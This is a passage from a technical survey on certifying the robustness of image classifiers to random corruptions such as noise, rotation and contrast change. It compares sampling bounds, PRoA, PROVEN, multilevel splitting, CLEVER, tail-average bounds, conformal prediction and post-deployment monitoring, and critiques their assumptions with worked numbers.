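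$$Z = \max_i |p_i - p_{T,i}|, \qquad d = \frac{p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}}{2}$$

If $Z < d$, the leading class's probability falls by less than half the gap and every other class's probability rises by less than half the gap, so the prediction can't change. For the cat in the introduction, with probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, $d$ is 0.365. The noise that changed these probabilities to 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06 gives $Z = 0.59$.

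A large $Z$ doesn't always mean a changed label. Probabilities of 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26 would give $Z = 0.40$, although "cat" still wins. The probability that $Z \ge d$ is therefore an upper limit on the probability that the label changes. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw 200 random corruptions of the picture and compute $Z$ for each.
2. For each of 500 values of $t$ between 0.0001 and 10,000, average $e^{tZ}$ over the draws and divide by $e^{td}$. Keep the smallest result.
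3. Repeat this 30 times with new draws, take the largest of the 30 results and divide it by 0.9.
4. Certify the picture if the final value is below the chosen limit and the clean prediction is right.

Steps 1 and 2 replace the true average in Chernoff's bound with a sample average, which may be too low. Taking the largest of 30 results is meant to correct for this. The proof assumes that $e^{tZ}$ has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, and uses a Cantelli-type inequality to limit the chance that one sample average falls below 90% of the true average. With 200 draws, that chance is at most one third, and the chance that all 30 are that low is at most $(1/3)^{30}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-15}$.

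The bound depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose $Z$ is 0.1 on 99.99% of draws and 0.9 on the rest, with $d = 0.365$. There is a 55% chance that none of the 6,000 draws is 0.9. In that case, every sample average of $e^{tZ}$ is $e^{0.1t}$, and the bound is $e^{-0.265t}/0.9$, which is practically zero at $t = 10{,}000$, although the true probability that $Z$ exceeds $d$ is one in 10,000. For large $t$, the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is about 100 times its mean, so the theorem offers no useful guarantee. The proof also treats $t$ as fixed, while the algorithm chooses it after seeing the draws.

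Pautov and colleagues tested 500 pictures in each experiment. Contrast change here means multiplying all pixel values by a factor, so it also changes the brightness. The table compares certified pictures with those the network classified correctly at every setting on a grid.

| Pictures and corruption | Training | Right on the whole grid | Certified below $10^{-4}$ | Certified below $10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
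| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | ordinary | 73.4% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast ±40% | ordinary | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | ordinary | 18.8% | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | with rotated digits | 98.0% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, contrast ±50% | ordinary | 98.8% | 97.2% | 96.0% |

Under contrast change, the method certified far fewer CIFAR-10 images than the network classified correctly on the grid. A likely reason is that contrast change often alters the confidence without changing the label, which raises $Z$ above $d$.

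If 6,000 draws produce no failure, counting alone bounds the probability of failure at 0.05%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to $10^{-10}$ depends entirely on the assumption about $e^{tZ}$. For rotation, many of the certificates may be right anyway, because 6,000 random angles within ±10 degrees are only 0.003 degrees apart on average, and a failing range would have to be extremely narrow for all of them to miss it. This argument is weaker when several settings vary at once. When Pautov and colleagues changed the size and brightness of MNIST digits together, they certified 13.4% of pictures at $10^{-10}$, but only 13.0% were classified correctly at every grid setting. If both figures refer to the same 500 pictures, at least two certified pictures failed at a grid setting. A failing region that covered 1% of each setting's range would have a probability of roughly one in a million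 or more, far above the certified limit.

### PRoA

*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) uses the same $Z$ and $d$ but records only whether $Z < d$ on each draw. It certifies that the label changes on at most 5% of draws. This is much weaker than a claim of $10^{-10}$, but it needs no assumption about the tail.

PRoA doesn't fix the number of draws in advance. A tester who checks an ordinary 95% bound after every draw and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to be misled. PRoA therefore uses an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality with a wider error margin that holds at all sample sizes at once:

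$$\varepsilon(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\delta)}{n}}$$

After $n$ draws, let $\hat\mu$ be the share of draws with $Z < d$. PRoA certifies the picture if $\hat\mu - \varepsilon(n) \ge 0.95$, rejects it if $\hat\mu + \varepsilon(n) < 0.95$, and otherwise keeps drawing, up to a limit such as 10,000 draws. At 99.99% confidence, a picture with no bad draws needs about 3,800 draws. A Clopper–Pearson test with the number of draws fixed in advance would need only 180. After 10,000 draws, the error margin is 3.1 percentage points, so pictures with between about 2% and 8% bad draws remain undecided.

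The table shows results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at 99.99% confidence.

| Corruption | Training | Right on a random draw | Certified | Right on the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±35° | ordinary | 76.8% | 32.0% | 26.9% |
| Rotation ±35° | adversarial | 74.5% | 15.4% | 16.5% |
| Brightness and contrast ±30% | ordinary | 92.7% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| Brightness and contrast ±30% | adversarial | 73.9% | 35.7% | 31.5% |

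With ordinary training, more pictures were certified than were classified correctly at every point on the grid, because the 5% tolerance allows the classifier to fail over a range of up to 3.5 degrees. Adversarial training made the results worse for both corruptions, so robustness to small pixel changes didn't carry over to these larger ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four larger networks on 500 ImageNet pictures. At a confidence of $1 - 10^{-10}$, they certified 41% to 54% of pictures for rotation and 34% to 65% for combined brightness and contrast changes. This took an average of about 5,000 to 10,000 draws per picture.

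### PROVEN

In *PROVEN*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018) work from the network's weights instead of random draws. Earlier worst-case methods could already find a linear function $A \cdot x + c$ that never exceeds the network's margin as long as every pixel stays within $\epsilon$ of its original value. If this linear function is positive, so is the margin. The linear function's distribution under noise is easy to handle because the function is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

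For independent noise that is symmetric and stays within $\pm\epsilon$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\text{margin} > 0) \ge 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\epsilon^2\|A\|^2}\right)$$

where $m$ is the positive value of the linear function at the clean picture. The result has no confidence level because it involves no sampling.

Allowing failures on 0.01% of noise draws, instead of guaranteeing against every change within $\pm\epsilon$, increased the certifiable $\epsilon$ by 76% for a two-layer MNIST network, 34% for a four-layer one and 11% for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The gain shrinks with depth because the linear approximation becomes less accurate. For the CIFAR-10 network, the certified $\epsilon$ was 0.0021, less than one of the 256 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Using random draws, Anderson and Sojoudi certified values of $\epsilon$ 7 to 44 times as large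 as PROVEN's on MNIST networks, with 99.999% confidence.

PROVEN's result is only approximate for Gaussian noise. It sets the standard deviation to at most a third of $\epsilon$, so that the noise on any one pixel has a 99.7% chance of staying within $\pm\epsilon$. If the noise is independent across pixels, all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit stay within that range in only about 12% of draws. In the other draws, the linear function may exceed the true margin.

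### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a misclassification score computed from the logits. Suppose the score is Gaussian with mean −4 and standard deviation 0.63, so the failure probability is about $10^{-10}$. The procedure starts with 10,000 random corruptions and sets the first level at about −3.2, the score that the worst 10% exceed. It keeps these 1,000 corruptions and copies them until there are 10,000 again.

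To make the copies differ from one another, the program proposes small random changes to each and accepts only those that keep the score above −3.2, using an acceptance rule that preserves the original noise distribution. The worst 10% of the new set score above about −2.5, which becomes the next level. After ten levels the score reaches zero, and the estimate is $0.1^{10}$. With 1,000 proposed changes per copy at each level, this takes about 90 million network evaluations, whereas establishing a bound of $10^{-10}$ by counting takes 30 billion.

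Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling on a small network that predicts whether cars will collide. Of the 500 properties they tested, 172 could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws found none for eight of them. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. On a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million weights, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough to compare.

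They also measured the failure probability of an MNIST network while training it to resist pixel changes of up to 0.1. Robustness to changes of 0.2 improved, but robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. A test that checks only whether any failure exists would have missed these gradual trends.

Splitting gives an estimate rather than an upper bound. It can miss failures in a small, isolated region because copies with higher scores may not lead to it. If the estimate falls below a preset minimum, the procedure stops and reports zero. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a test of whether the failure probability is below a critical level, with theoretical guarantees for finite samples. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023)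 speeds up the estimate by using gradients, which measure how the network's output changes with each pixel.

Importance sampling, an older alternative, draws noise mainly near the most likely failures and then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. A linear classifier with two classes has one most likely failure, the nearest point on the decision boundary. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tested the method on an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons and Gaussian noise. Even this small network had a huge number of such points, and leaving out important ones can make the estimated probability of failure too low.

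### Extreme value theory and CLEVER

Extreme value theory extrapolates from the worst observed cases to worse ones. It shows that, under broad conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) describes the corresponding tails as exponential, heavy or bounded. The shape parameter $\xi$ is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavy one and negative for a bounded one.

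For scores above a high threshold $a$, the matching formula is

$$\Pr(S > a + y \mid S > a) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Suppose 1% of draws have a logit score above −2, and these exceed −2 by 0.4 on average. The estimated failure probability depends strongly on $\xi$:

| Shape $\xi$ | Tail | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | bounded, ends at 0 | 0 |
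| −0.2 | bounded, ends at 0.4 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | exponential | 0.00007 |
| 0.2 | heavy | 0.0002 |

All four rows fit the same share of draws and the same average excess. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) reports that a small test set gives reliable estimates of both quantities over a wide range of thresholds. It tested networks that approximate mathematical functions, not image classifiers, so the result doesn't establish how well the method works for corrupted images.

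CLEVER, an early application of extreme value theory to image classifiers, estimates the distance to the nearest error rather than a failure probability. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the guaranteed distance $m/L$ from the section on the misclassification score, where $m$ is the margin and $L$ the Lipschitz constant. To estimate $L$, they compute the length of the margin's gradient at 1,024 random points around a picture and keep the largest value. They repeat this 500 times, fit a bounded extreme value distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper end as the estimate. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at a preset maximum.

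The fitted distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly all pictures. But for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, an attack found an error at a smaller Euclidean distance than the CLEVER score for 15% to 25% of pictures, depending on the target class. For two other networks, the share was at most 4%.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds every pixel to one of a fixed set of values before the network receives it. The output then jumps where a rounded value changes and is constant almost everywhere else, so the gradient at a random point is almost always zero. CLEVER therefore rates the network as extremely robust even if it is as fragile as before.

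CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that their method is a tool for designers who know how the network works and can compute the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. With this change, rounding lowered the average score of an ImageNet network from 0.142 to 0.102 for the most likely wrong class, so it no longer made the network look more robust. This answers the specific counterexample but not the general objection, because random points can still miss a small region with a steep gradient. The results for Inception-v3 show that the score can be too high even without rounding.

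### Probabilistic verification in 2025 and 2026

Recent work aims to guarantee limits on the failure probability without the statistical uncertainty of random sampling. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the possible inputs into regions and look for those that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe regions have a total probability of 97% and the unsafe ones 1%, the failure probability must lie between 1% and 3%. Random samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs guide the division, and further splitting narrows the range. *BaB-prob* (2025) also divides the problem into smaller cases, but splits on the signals inside the network.

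Dividing up inputs is most promising for corruptions with few parameters. A 60-degree range of rotation can be divided into 600 intervals of 0.1 degrees, whereas halving the range of each of the 3,072 noise values in a CIFAR-10 image would make $2^{3072}$ regions. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) presents RF-ProVe, a method that gives up some certainty to handle larger problems. It uses randomised decision trees to describe the inputs that lead to a given output, and guarantees with high confidence that the description covers most of these inputs and includes few others.

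*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) addresses the same stopping problem as PRoA, but for control systems. It tests many candidate margins at once and limits the chance of ever certifying a wrong one, however long the monitoring lasts. For a classifier, a similar method could certify several score thresholds at once while images keep arriving. Another newer paper, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, still relies on counting. It uses Clopper–Pearson bounds for individual software tools, then calculates how often a system built from them can fail.

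### Whether the sampled distribution is the right one

The main objection to all these bounds is that they hold only for the distribution assumed in the calculation. If a classifier fails on a picture only when it is rotated by between 9.99 and 10 degrees, an angle drawn uniformly from ±10 degrees causes a failure 0.05% of the time, but a camera mounted at 9.995 degrees causes one every time.

For rotation and contrast, a certified bound can still be useful when the distribution in use differs moderately from the one tested. If no angle is more than $r$ times as likely in use as in the test, the failure probability is at most $r$ times the certified bound. For example, if the test draws angles uniformly within ±30 degrees, and angles in use follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, cut off at ±30, then $r$ is 2.4 and a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.24%.

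The same argument fails for noise because noise changes so many pixel values at once. Reducing the noise level $\sigma$ from 0.10 to 0.09 on a CIFAR-10 picture makes some noise patterns about $10^{140}$ times as likely, so the bound is useless. A tester has to either test each noise level separately or draw $\sigma$ at random as part of the test.

Supporters of probabilistic bounds reply that worst-case analysis describes events that may never occur. Webb and colleagues, like Zhao, think an acceptable level of risk is enough for most applications, and add that a perfectly robust classifier is usually impossible to achieve. They accept that the nearest failure may matter more when there is an attacker.

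How often the system runs also matters. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second fails about once every nine hours if the failure probability is one in a million, and 1.5 times a second if it is 5%, PRoA's tolerance. In a fleet of 1,000 such cameras, a one-in-a-million probability means a failure about every 33 seconds.

The argument for certifying a failure probability rather than worst-case robustness is most convincing for Gaussian noise. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5. If a flat decision boundary lies at a distance of 0.5 from the image, about one draw in 3.5 million crosses it. A worst-case certificate can't extend beyond a radius of 0.5, so it covers practically none of the noise that occurs, even though nearly all of that noise doesn't change the classification.

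The objection is stronger for rotation and contrast. A tilted camera or poor lighting can hold the angle or contrast level constant for hours, so what matters is often whether the classifier fails at that setting, not its failure rate across a range.

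## Certifying how bad the worst cases are, and under which distribution

A bound on the failure probability doesn't measure how confident the errors are. Suppose two classifiers both fail on 4% of noise draws and score −0.9 on the rest. When they fail, the first scores +0.05 and the second +0.9. Both satisfy a certificate that the failure probability is below 5%, although only the second makes confident errors. The tail average, which is the mean score over a chosen fraction of cases with the worst scores, distinguishes them: over the worst 5% of draws, it is −0.14 for the first classifier and 0.54 for the second.

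### From a tail average to a share of errors

A bound on the tail average also limits how many errors there are. If the worst 5% of cases have an average score of at most zero, then no more than 5% of cases can be above zero, because otherwise the whole worst 5% would be positive. Probability scores never fall below −1, which makes a sharper statement possible. If the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ has an average of $\tau$, and $t$ is a threshold no lower than $\tau$, then

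$$\Pr(S > t) \le \varepsilon\,\frac{1+\tau}{1+t}$$

For the first classifier, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\tau = -0.14$, this limits failures to 4.3% of draws and confident errors (scores above 0.5) to 2.9%.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) relies on the fact that the tail average is the tightest convex upper bound on a quantile. Convex functions are easier to minimise, so engineers can train a network to minimise the tail average when minimising the quantile itself would be impractical.

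At $\varepsilon = 1$ the tail average is the ordinary mean, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero it approaches the worst possible score. The tail average at any single $\varepsilon$ can hide a smaller group of bad cases. For example, if one draw in 1,000 moves from −0.9 to +1, the average of the worst 5% rises by less than 0.04.

### Using only the mean and standard deviation

Suppose a tester knows the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the score but nothing about the shape of its distribution. Li (2016), in *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures*, gives the largest tail average that any such distribution can have:

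$$T_\varepsilon \le \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

The table uses a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. For comparison, it includes the multiplier of $\sigma$ for a Gaussian distribution.

| Worst fraction | Multiplier, any distribution | Bound on the tail average | Multiplier, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.00 | −0.40 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 3.00 | −0.20 | 1.75 |
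| 5% | 4.36 | +0.07 | 2.06 |
| 1% | 9.95 | +1.19 | 2.67 |

The bound certifies that the worst 20% are safe on average, but not the worst 5%. A positive bound means that this mean and standard deviation are not enough to rule out failure there, not that the classifier does fail. The bound in the last row is useless because a probability score can't exceed 1.

The formula follows from the definition of the tail average as a minimum over a threshold $a$. For each $a$, the tester needs a limit on the average excess $\mathbb{E}[\max(S-a,0)]$. Scarf found the exact limit in 1958 while studying how much stock a newsvendor should order, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a proof:

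$$\mathbb{E}[\max(S-a,0)] \le \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(a-\mu)^2}-(a-\mu)\right)$$

For the worst 5%, the best threshold is $a = -0.387$. The average excess over this threshold is at most 0.0229, which gives an upper bound of $-0.387 + 0.0229/0.05 \approx 0.07$.

A distribution with 5% of draws at +0.07 and the other 95% at −0.85 reaches this limit. All the draws in its tail have the same score, so the tail average equals the score at which the tail begins. This is why Li's formula gives the same value for the worst-case quantile and the worst-case tail average. For the same reason, the tail-average bound crosses zero at exactly $\varepsilon = 5.9\%$, which is the bound on the failure probability that Cantelli's inequality gave for the same mean and standard deviation.

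Li extends the formula to weighted averages of all quantiles, provided that worse quantiles never get less weight than better ones. If $\phi(p)$ is the weight at quantile $p$, the multiplier becomes $\sqrt{\int_0^1 \phi(p)^2\,dp - 1}$. For example, a weight that rises steadily from 0 to 2 gives a multiplier of 0.58 and a bound of −0.68. A tester who finds any single cut-off arbitrary could use this kind of average instead.

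For a linear classifier with two classes, the same multiplier applies directly to the pixel noise. With a logit margin of 4 and a spread of 2, the wrong class leads by an average of 0.1 logits in the worst 5% of Gaussian draws. Other noise with the same mean and covariance can raise that average lead to as much as 4.7.

The bound is sensitive to errors in the estimated standard deviation. If the true value were 0.25 instead of 0.2, the bound for the worst 5% would rise from 0.07 to 0.29.

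### Kishida's method for neural networks

Kishida starts from the pictures instead of the scores. Her method takes the mean and covariance of the pixel values and covers every distribution that shares them. It uses three kinds of constraint, all written with squares and products of the network's signals:

- **Input:** a chosen quadratic function of the pixels has a worst-case tail average of at most zero.
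- **Network:** a neuron that turns $z$ into $u = \max(0,z)$ always satisfies $u \ge 0$, $u \ge z$ and $u(u-z) = 0$.
- **Output:** a quadratic function that describes unsafe outputs must have a worst-case tail average of at most zero.

Each constraint corresponds to a matrix. A solver searches for weights on the network constraints so that the sum of the three matrices has no positive eigenvalue. If it succeeds, the output function is no larger than the input function for every picture. The output function's tail average therefore can't exceed the input function's under any distribution, and the input constraint already keeps the input function's tail average below zero.

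Kishida tested the method on the digit classifier from the earlier sections, which has 64 inputs (one per pixel of an 8-by-8 picture), one layer of 32 neurons and 10 outputs. She computed the mean and covariance of the pictures of the digit 6, then drew samples from six distributions with that mean and covariance. The table gives the logit margins, where a positive margin means the classifier is right. The last column applies Li's formula to each row. For the worst 20%, the formula subtracts two standard deviations from the mean.

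| Input distribution | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Share right | Average of the worst 20% | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.11 | 1.14 | 100% | 6.45 | 5.83 |
| Normal | 7.12 | 1.93 | 100% | 4.28 | 3.26 |
| Power law | 7.64 | 2.80 | 97.3% | 3.94 | 2.04 |
| Lognormal | 7.42 | 2.38 | 98.6% | 3.87 | 2.67 |
| Weibull | 7.32 | 2.27 | 98.5% | 3.83 | 2.79 |
| Student's t | 5.84 | 4.34 | 94.3% | −0.09 | −2.85 |

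Only the t-distribution has a negative tail average. Its median margin is 6.80, and most predictions are correct even among its worst 20%. If those correct predictions had an average margin of 2, the errors in that group would need to average about −5.3.

The inputs had the same mean and covariance in all six rows, but the network is not linear, so the standard deviation of the margin ranged from 1.14 to 4.34. Knowing the spread of the pixels is therefore not enough to apply Li's formula to the score, and Kishida's matrices are meant to supply the missing information.

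The last row doesn't fit Kishida's expectation that every distribution with the right mean and covariance would meet the output constraint. This may be because she defines safety separately for each rival digit, while the table uses whichever rival is highest on each sample. The tail average can be safe for each of the nine rivals separately but unsafe when taken over the highest rival on each sample. The value is also close enough to zero that random sampling from a heavy-tailed distribution could explain it. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

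Matrix size is the main practical limit. Each matrix has one row for every input and neuron, plus one, which comes to 97 rows in this experiment. A CIFAR-10 network with a single layer of 1,000 neurons would need 4,073 rows and about 8 million distinct entries, and current image networks are far larger. Kishida shows how to write residual and recurrent networks in the same form, but this doesn't make the matrices smaller.

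Covering every distribution with a given covariance is also very conservative in high dimensions. An ellipsoidal input constraint around the mean must extend $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times as far as a typical draw, which is about 4.5 times as far for the worst 5% ($\varepsilon = 0.05$). For noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ on a CIFAR-10 image, that is a distance of about 25, almost half the distance between an all-black and an all-white image.

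### Bayesian networks under noise, rotation and contrast

A Bayesian neural network has random weights, so its score varies even on a fixed picture. In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind PRoA, certify the tail average of the misclassification score defined earlier, drawing both the corruption and the weights at random.

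Zhang and colleagues begin with a plot of the whole score distribution for a handwritten-digit network under Gaussian noise, contrast change and rotation. Such data are otherwise lacking, as noted in the section on the average and the tail. Each corruption produced a separate bump in the upper tail, between about −0.1 and 0.1 for noise, 0.1 and 0.3 for contrast, and 0.25 and 0.75 for rotation. Zhang and colleagues describe all three as confident errors, but only part of the rotation bump exceeds the 0.5 threshold, and half of the noise bump is below zero, where the classification is correct. The plot does suggest that the three corruptions have different tails and that rotation has the worst one.

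To certify a tail average, the method draws $N$ scores and averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. With enough draws, the sampled distribution is probably close to the true one in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the worst case, all of that movement happens inside the tail, and the tail average is wrong by up to $1/\alpha$ times the distance. Halving $\alpha$ therefore roughly quadruples the number of draws needed for the same error bound.

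Estimating the digit network's score with an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence takes 2,520 draws for the plain mean, 9,835 for the worst half and 38,844 for the worst quarter. By the same rule, the worst 5% would take about a million. The proof also assumes independent draws, but the method as described runs every sampled set of weights on every sampled picture. With 100 sets of weights and 100 pictures, the resulting 10,000 scores come from only 200 independent draws.

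The main results cover handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The noise was bounded at 0.1 per pixel, not Gaussian. Rotations were within ±45 degrees for digits and ±15 degrees for clothing, and the contrast factors were 0.5 and 0.9. Every value has a certified error of ±0.1.

| Pictures | Cases | Bounded noise | Rotation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | all | −0.999 | −0.998 | −0.997 |
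| Digits | worst half | −0.999 | −0.998 | −0.993 |
| Digits | worst quarter | −0.999 | −0.997 | −0.986 |
| Clothing | all | −0.191 | −0.119 | −0.152 |
| Clothing | worst half | 0.443 | 0.525 | 0.562 |
| Clothing | worst quarter | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.849 |

For digits, even the worst quarter of cases is almost perfect, with an average score of −0.997. At most 0.06% of all cases could then score above 0.25, or at most about 2% if we allow for the certified error. This is hard to reconcile with the rotation bump in the opening plot, which may show different pictures or stronger corruption.

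The clothing results show why the mean is a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues take the negative means as a sign of overall robustness, but the worst quarter of cases consists largely of very confident errors. Under noise, that quarter averages 0.89, and subtraction gives about 0 for the next quarter and −0.83 for the better half. However, a quarter of all cases is not a rare tail. The study also has no figures for uncorrupted clothing images, so it doesn't show how many of these errors the corruption caused.

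The certified interval for the mean score on digits was 0.1 wide and took 4 seconds to compute. BNN-DP, an earlier method that bounds the network's output over a whole region of inputs, took 25 seconds and gave an interval 1.57 wide. The narrower interval is a weaker kind of guarantee, because it depends on the distribution from which the tester drew the corruptions.

### When the corruption differs from the assumed one

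The previous section showed that a failure-probability bound grows by at most a factor $r$ if no setting is more than $r$ times as likely in use as in the test. Under the same condition, the average over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases in use is at most the average over the worst fraction $\varepsilon/r$ of cases in the test.

In the earlier rotation example, the logit score climbs from −4 at 25 degrees to 6 at 30. With uniform angles in the test and normally distributed ones in use, as in the previous section, $r$ is 2.4. The worst 5% in use can then be no worse on average than the worst 2.1% in the test, which average 4.75. The true average is about −3.6, because the normal distribution makes the dangerous angles rarer, whereas the rule also has to cover distributions that make them more common.

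Researchers also use sets of distributions that differ from the assumed one by a limited total amount, and call guarantees over such a set distributionally robust. One measure of the difference is the chi-squared divergence, here half the average squared deviation of the likelihood ratio from 1. With a budget of $\delta$, a failure probability $q$ can rise to at most

$$q + \sqrt{2\delta\,q(1-q)}$$

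A small shift can raise the probability of the rarest failures by the largest factor. With $\delta = 0.005$, a failure probability of 10% can rise to 13%, while one of 0.1% can rise to 0.42%. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) computes the worst tail average over the same kind of set. Instead of searching over all distributions, it minimises over three numbers, using a million samples from the assumed distribution. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) derives formulas for several other sets within one theory and applies them to financial portfolios.

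The Wasserstein distance can instead limit how far pictures move on average. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) describes the standard bound, in which the worst average loss is at most the current average plus the Lipschitz constant times the allowed distance. If the mean logit score is −4, the constant is 10 and the allowed distance is 0.2, the mean can rise to at most −2. Scores in the tail can rise much more. If only 5% of the pictures move, each can move by 4, which could raise its score by up to 40.

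Chu tightens the bound on the average by replacing the straight line with a curve. For each distance, Chu takes the largest rise in loss that moving any data point by up to that distance can cause. The certificate uses the lowest concave curve above these values, which accounts for budgets spread unevenly over the data. A probability score cannot rise by more than 2, so the curve levels off while the straight line keeps climbing. The largest rise is difficult to find for a deep network, so Chu replaces it with an upper estimate computed layer by layer.

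Distance budgets are poorly suited to Gaussian noise. A budget large enough to include noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 also includes distributions in which every image moves as far as the noise would move it, about 5.5, but in its most harmful direction. Hardly any classifier would remain accurate on those images.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted label with a set of labels that should contain the true one. The tester takes, say, 1,000 labelled pictures, computes one minus the probability of the true class for each, and uses the 901st smallest value as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.97, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 0.03. As long as new pictures come from the same source as the 1,000, the coverage, which is the percentage of lists that contain the true label, is at least 90%, however unreliable the network's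 probabilities are.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested the method on clean ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-152. Mean coverage was 90.1%, but only 55% of the calibration samples gave at least 90% coverage. An exact correction raised this share to 90% and lengthened the average list from 1.8 labels to 2.0. The correction uses the same binomial calculation as bounding a failure probability from a count of failures. At 95% confidence, certifying 99% coverage takes at least 299 calibration pictures, and bounding a failure probability at 1% takes 299 tests without a failure.

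Coverage limits how often the true label is missing from the list. Like a failure probability, it does not limit how confident the network is in a wrong label when that happens.

Corruption breaks the assumption that new pictures resemble the calibration pictures. Long and colleagues calibrated on clean pictures and tested on ImageNet-C. Under Gaussian noise, coverage fell from 87% at the mildest severity to 50% at the strongest.

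They then tested methods that allow in advance for a shift. In these methods, $\eta$ is how much every score may change, and $\rho$ is the share of cases that may change without limit. The methods raise the threshold to a higher quantile to allow for $\rho$, then add $\eta$. The table gives results for mild motion blur, the case that Long and colleagues report in detail. The last column is the share of trials in which the system listed all 1,000 labels.

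| Method | Mean coverage | Calibration samples with coverage of at least 90% | Median number of labels | All labels listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for shift | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| $\eta$ only | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| $\eta$ and $\rho$, average guarantee | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| $\eta$ and $\rho$, guarantee for most samples | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| The same, with a Wasserstein margin | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

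Even for mild blur, the most dependable of the usable methods nearly quadrupled the length of the list, from 1.8 labels to 6.8. The Wasserstein margin did worse because it adds a constant to a threshold already close to 1. Once the threshold passes 1, every label qualifies.

The budgets are the weak point. Long and colleagues chose $\eta$ and $\rho$ so that one of the methods reached 90% coverage at the mildest severity. Choosing them this way requires labelled corrupted pictures. The same budgets worked at the two mildest levels but failed at more severe ones. Raising $\rho$ alone cannot cover the strongest noise. A drop in coverage from 90% to 50% means that at least 40% of cases changed, but the theorem requires $\rho$ to be smaller than the allowed error rate of 10%. A larger $\eta$ would soon put every label on the list.

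A tester who has labelled pictures with the expected corruption can calibrate on them. The ordinary guarantee then applies to that corruption, but the lists are longer.

### Monitoring after deployment

No budget chosen in advance is certain to be large enough, so a team may also want to check the classifier while it is in use. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) use a fixed labelled test set to compute an upper bound on the average loss before deployment. They then compute a lower bound on the average loss in use and update it as true labels arrive. The system raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

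Suppose a classifier gets 5% of 10,000 test pictures wrong. Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error rate below 6.4% with 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the error rate during use passes 11.4%. That lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, also with 97.5% confidence, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. A change in the pictures that doesn't affect the error rate, such as a slight, harmless loss of contrast, should not trigger the alarm.

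The method works for any bounded loss, including the misclassification score on probabilities and a simple count of confident errors, but not logit scores or cross-entropy. Monitoring confident errors separately makes sense because their share can double while the total error rate barely changes.

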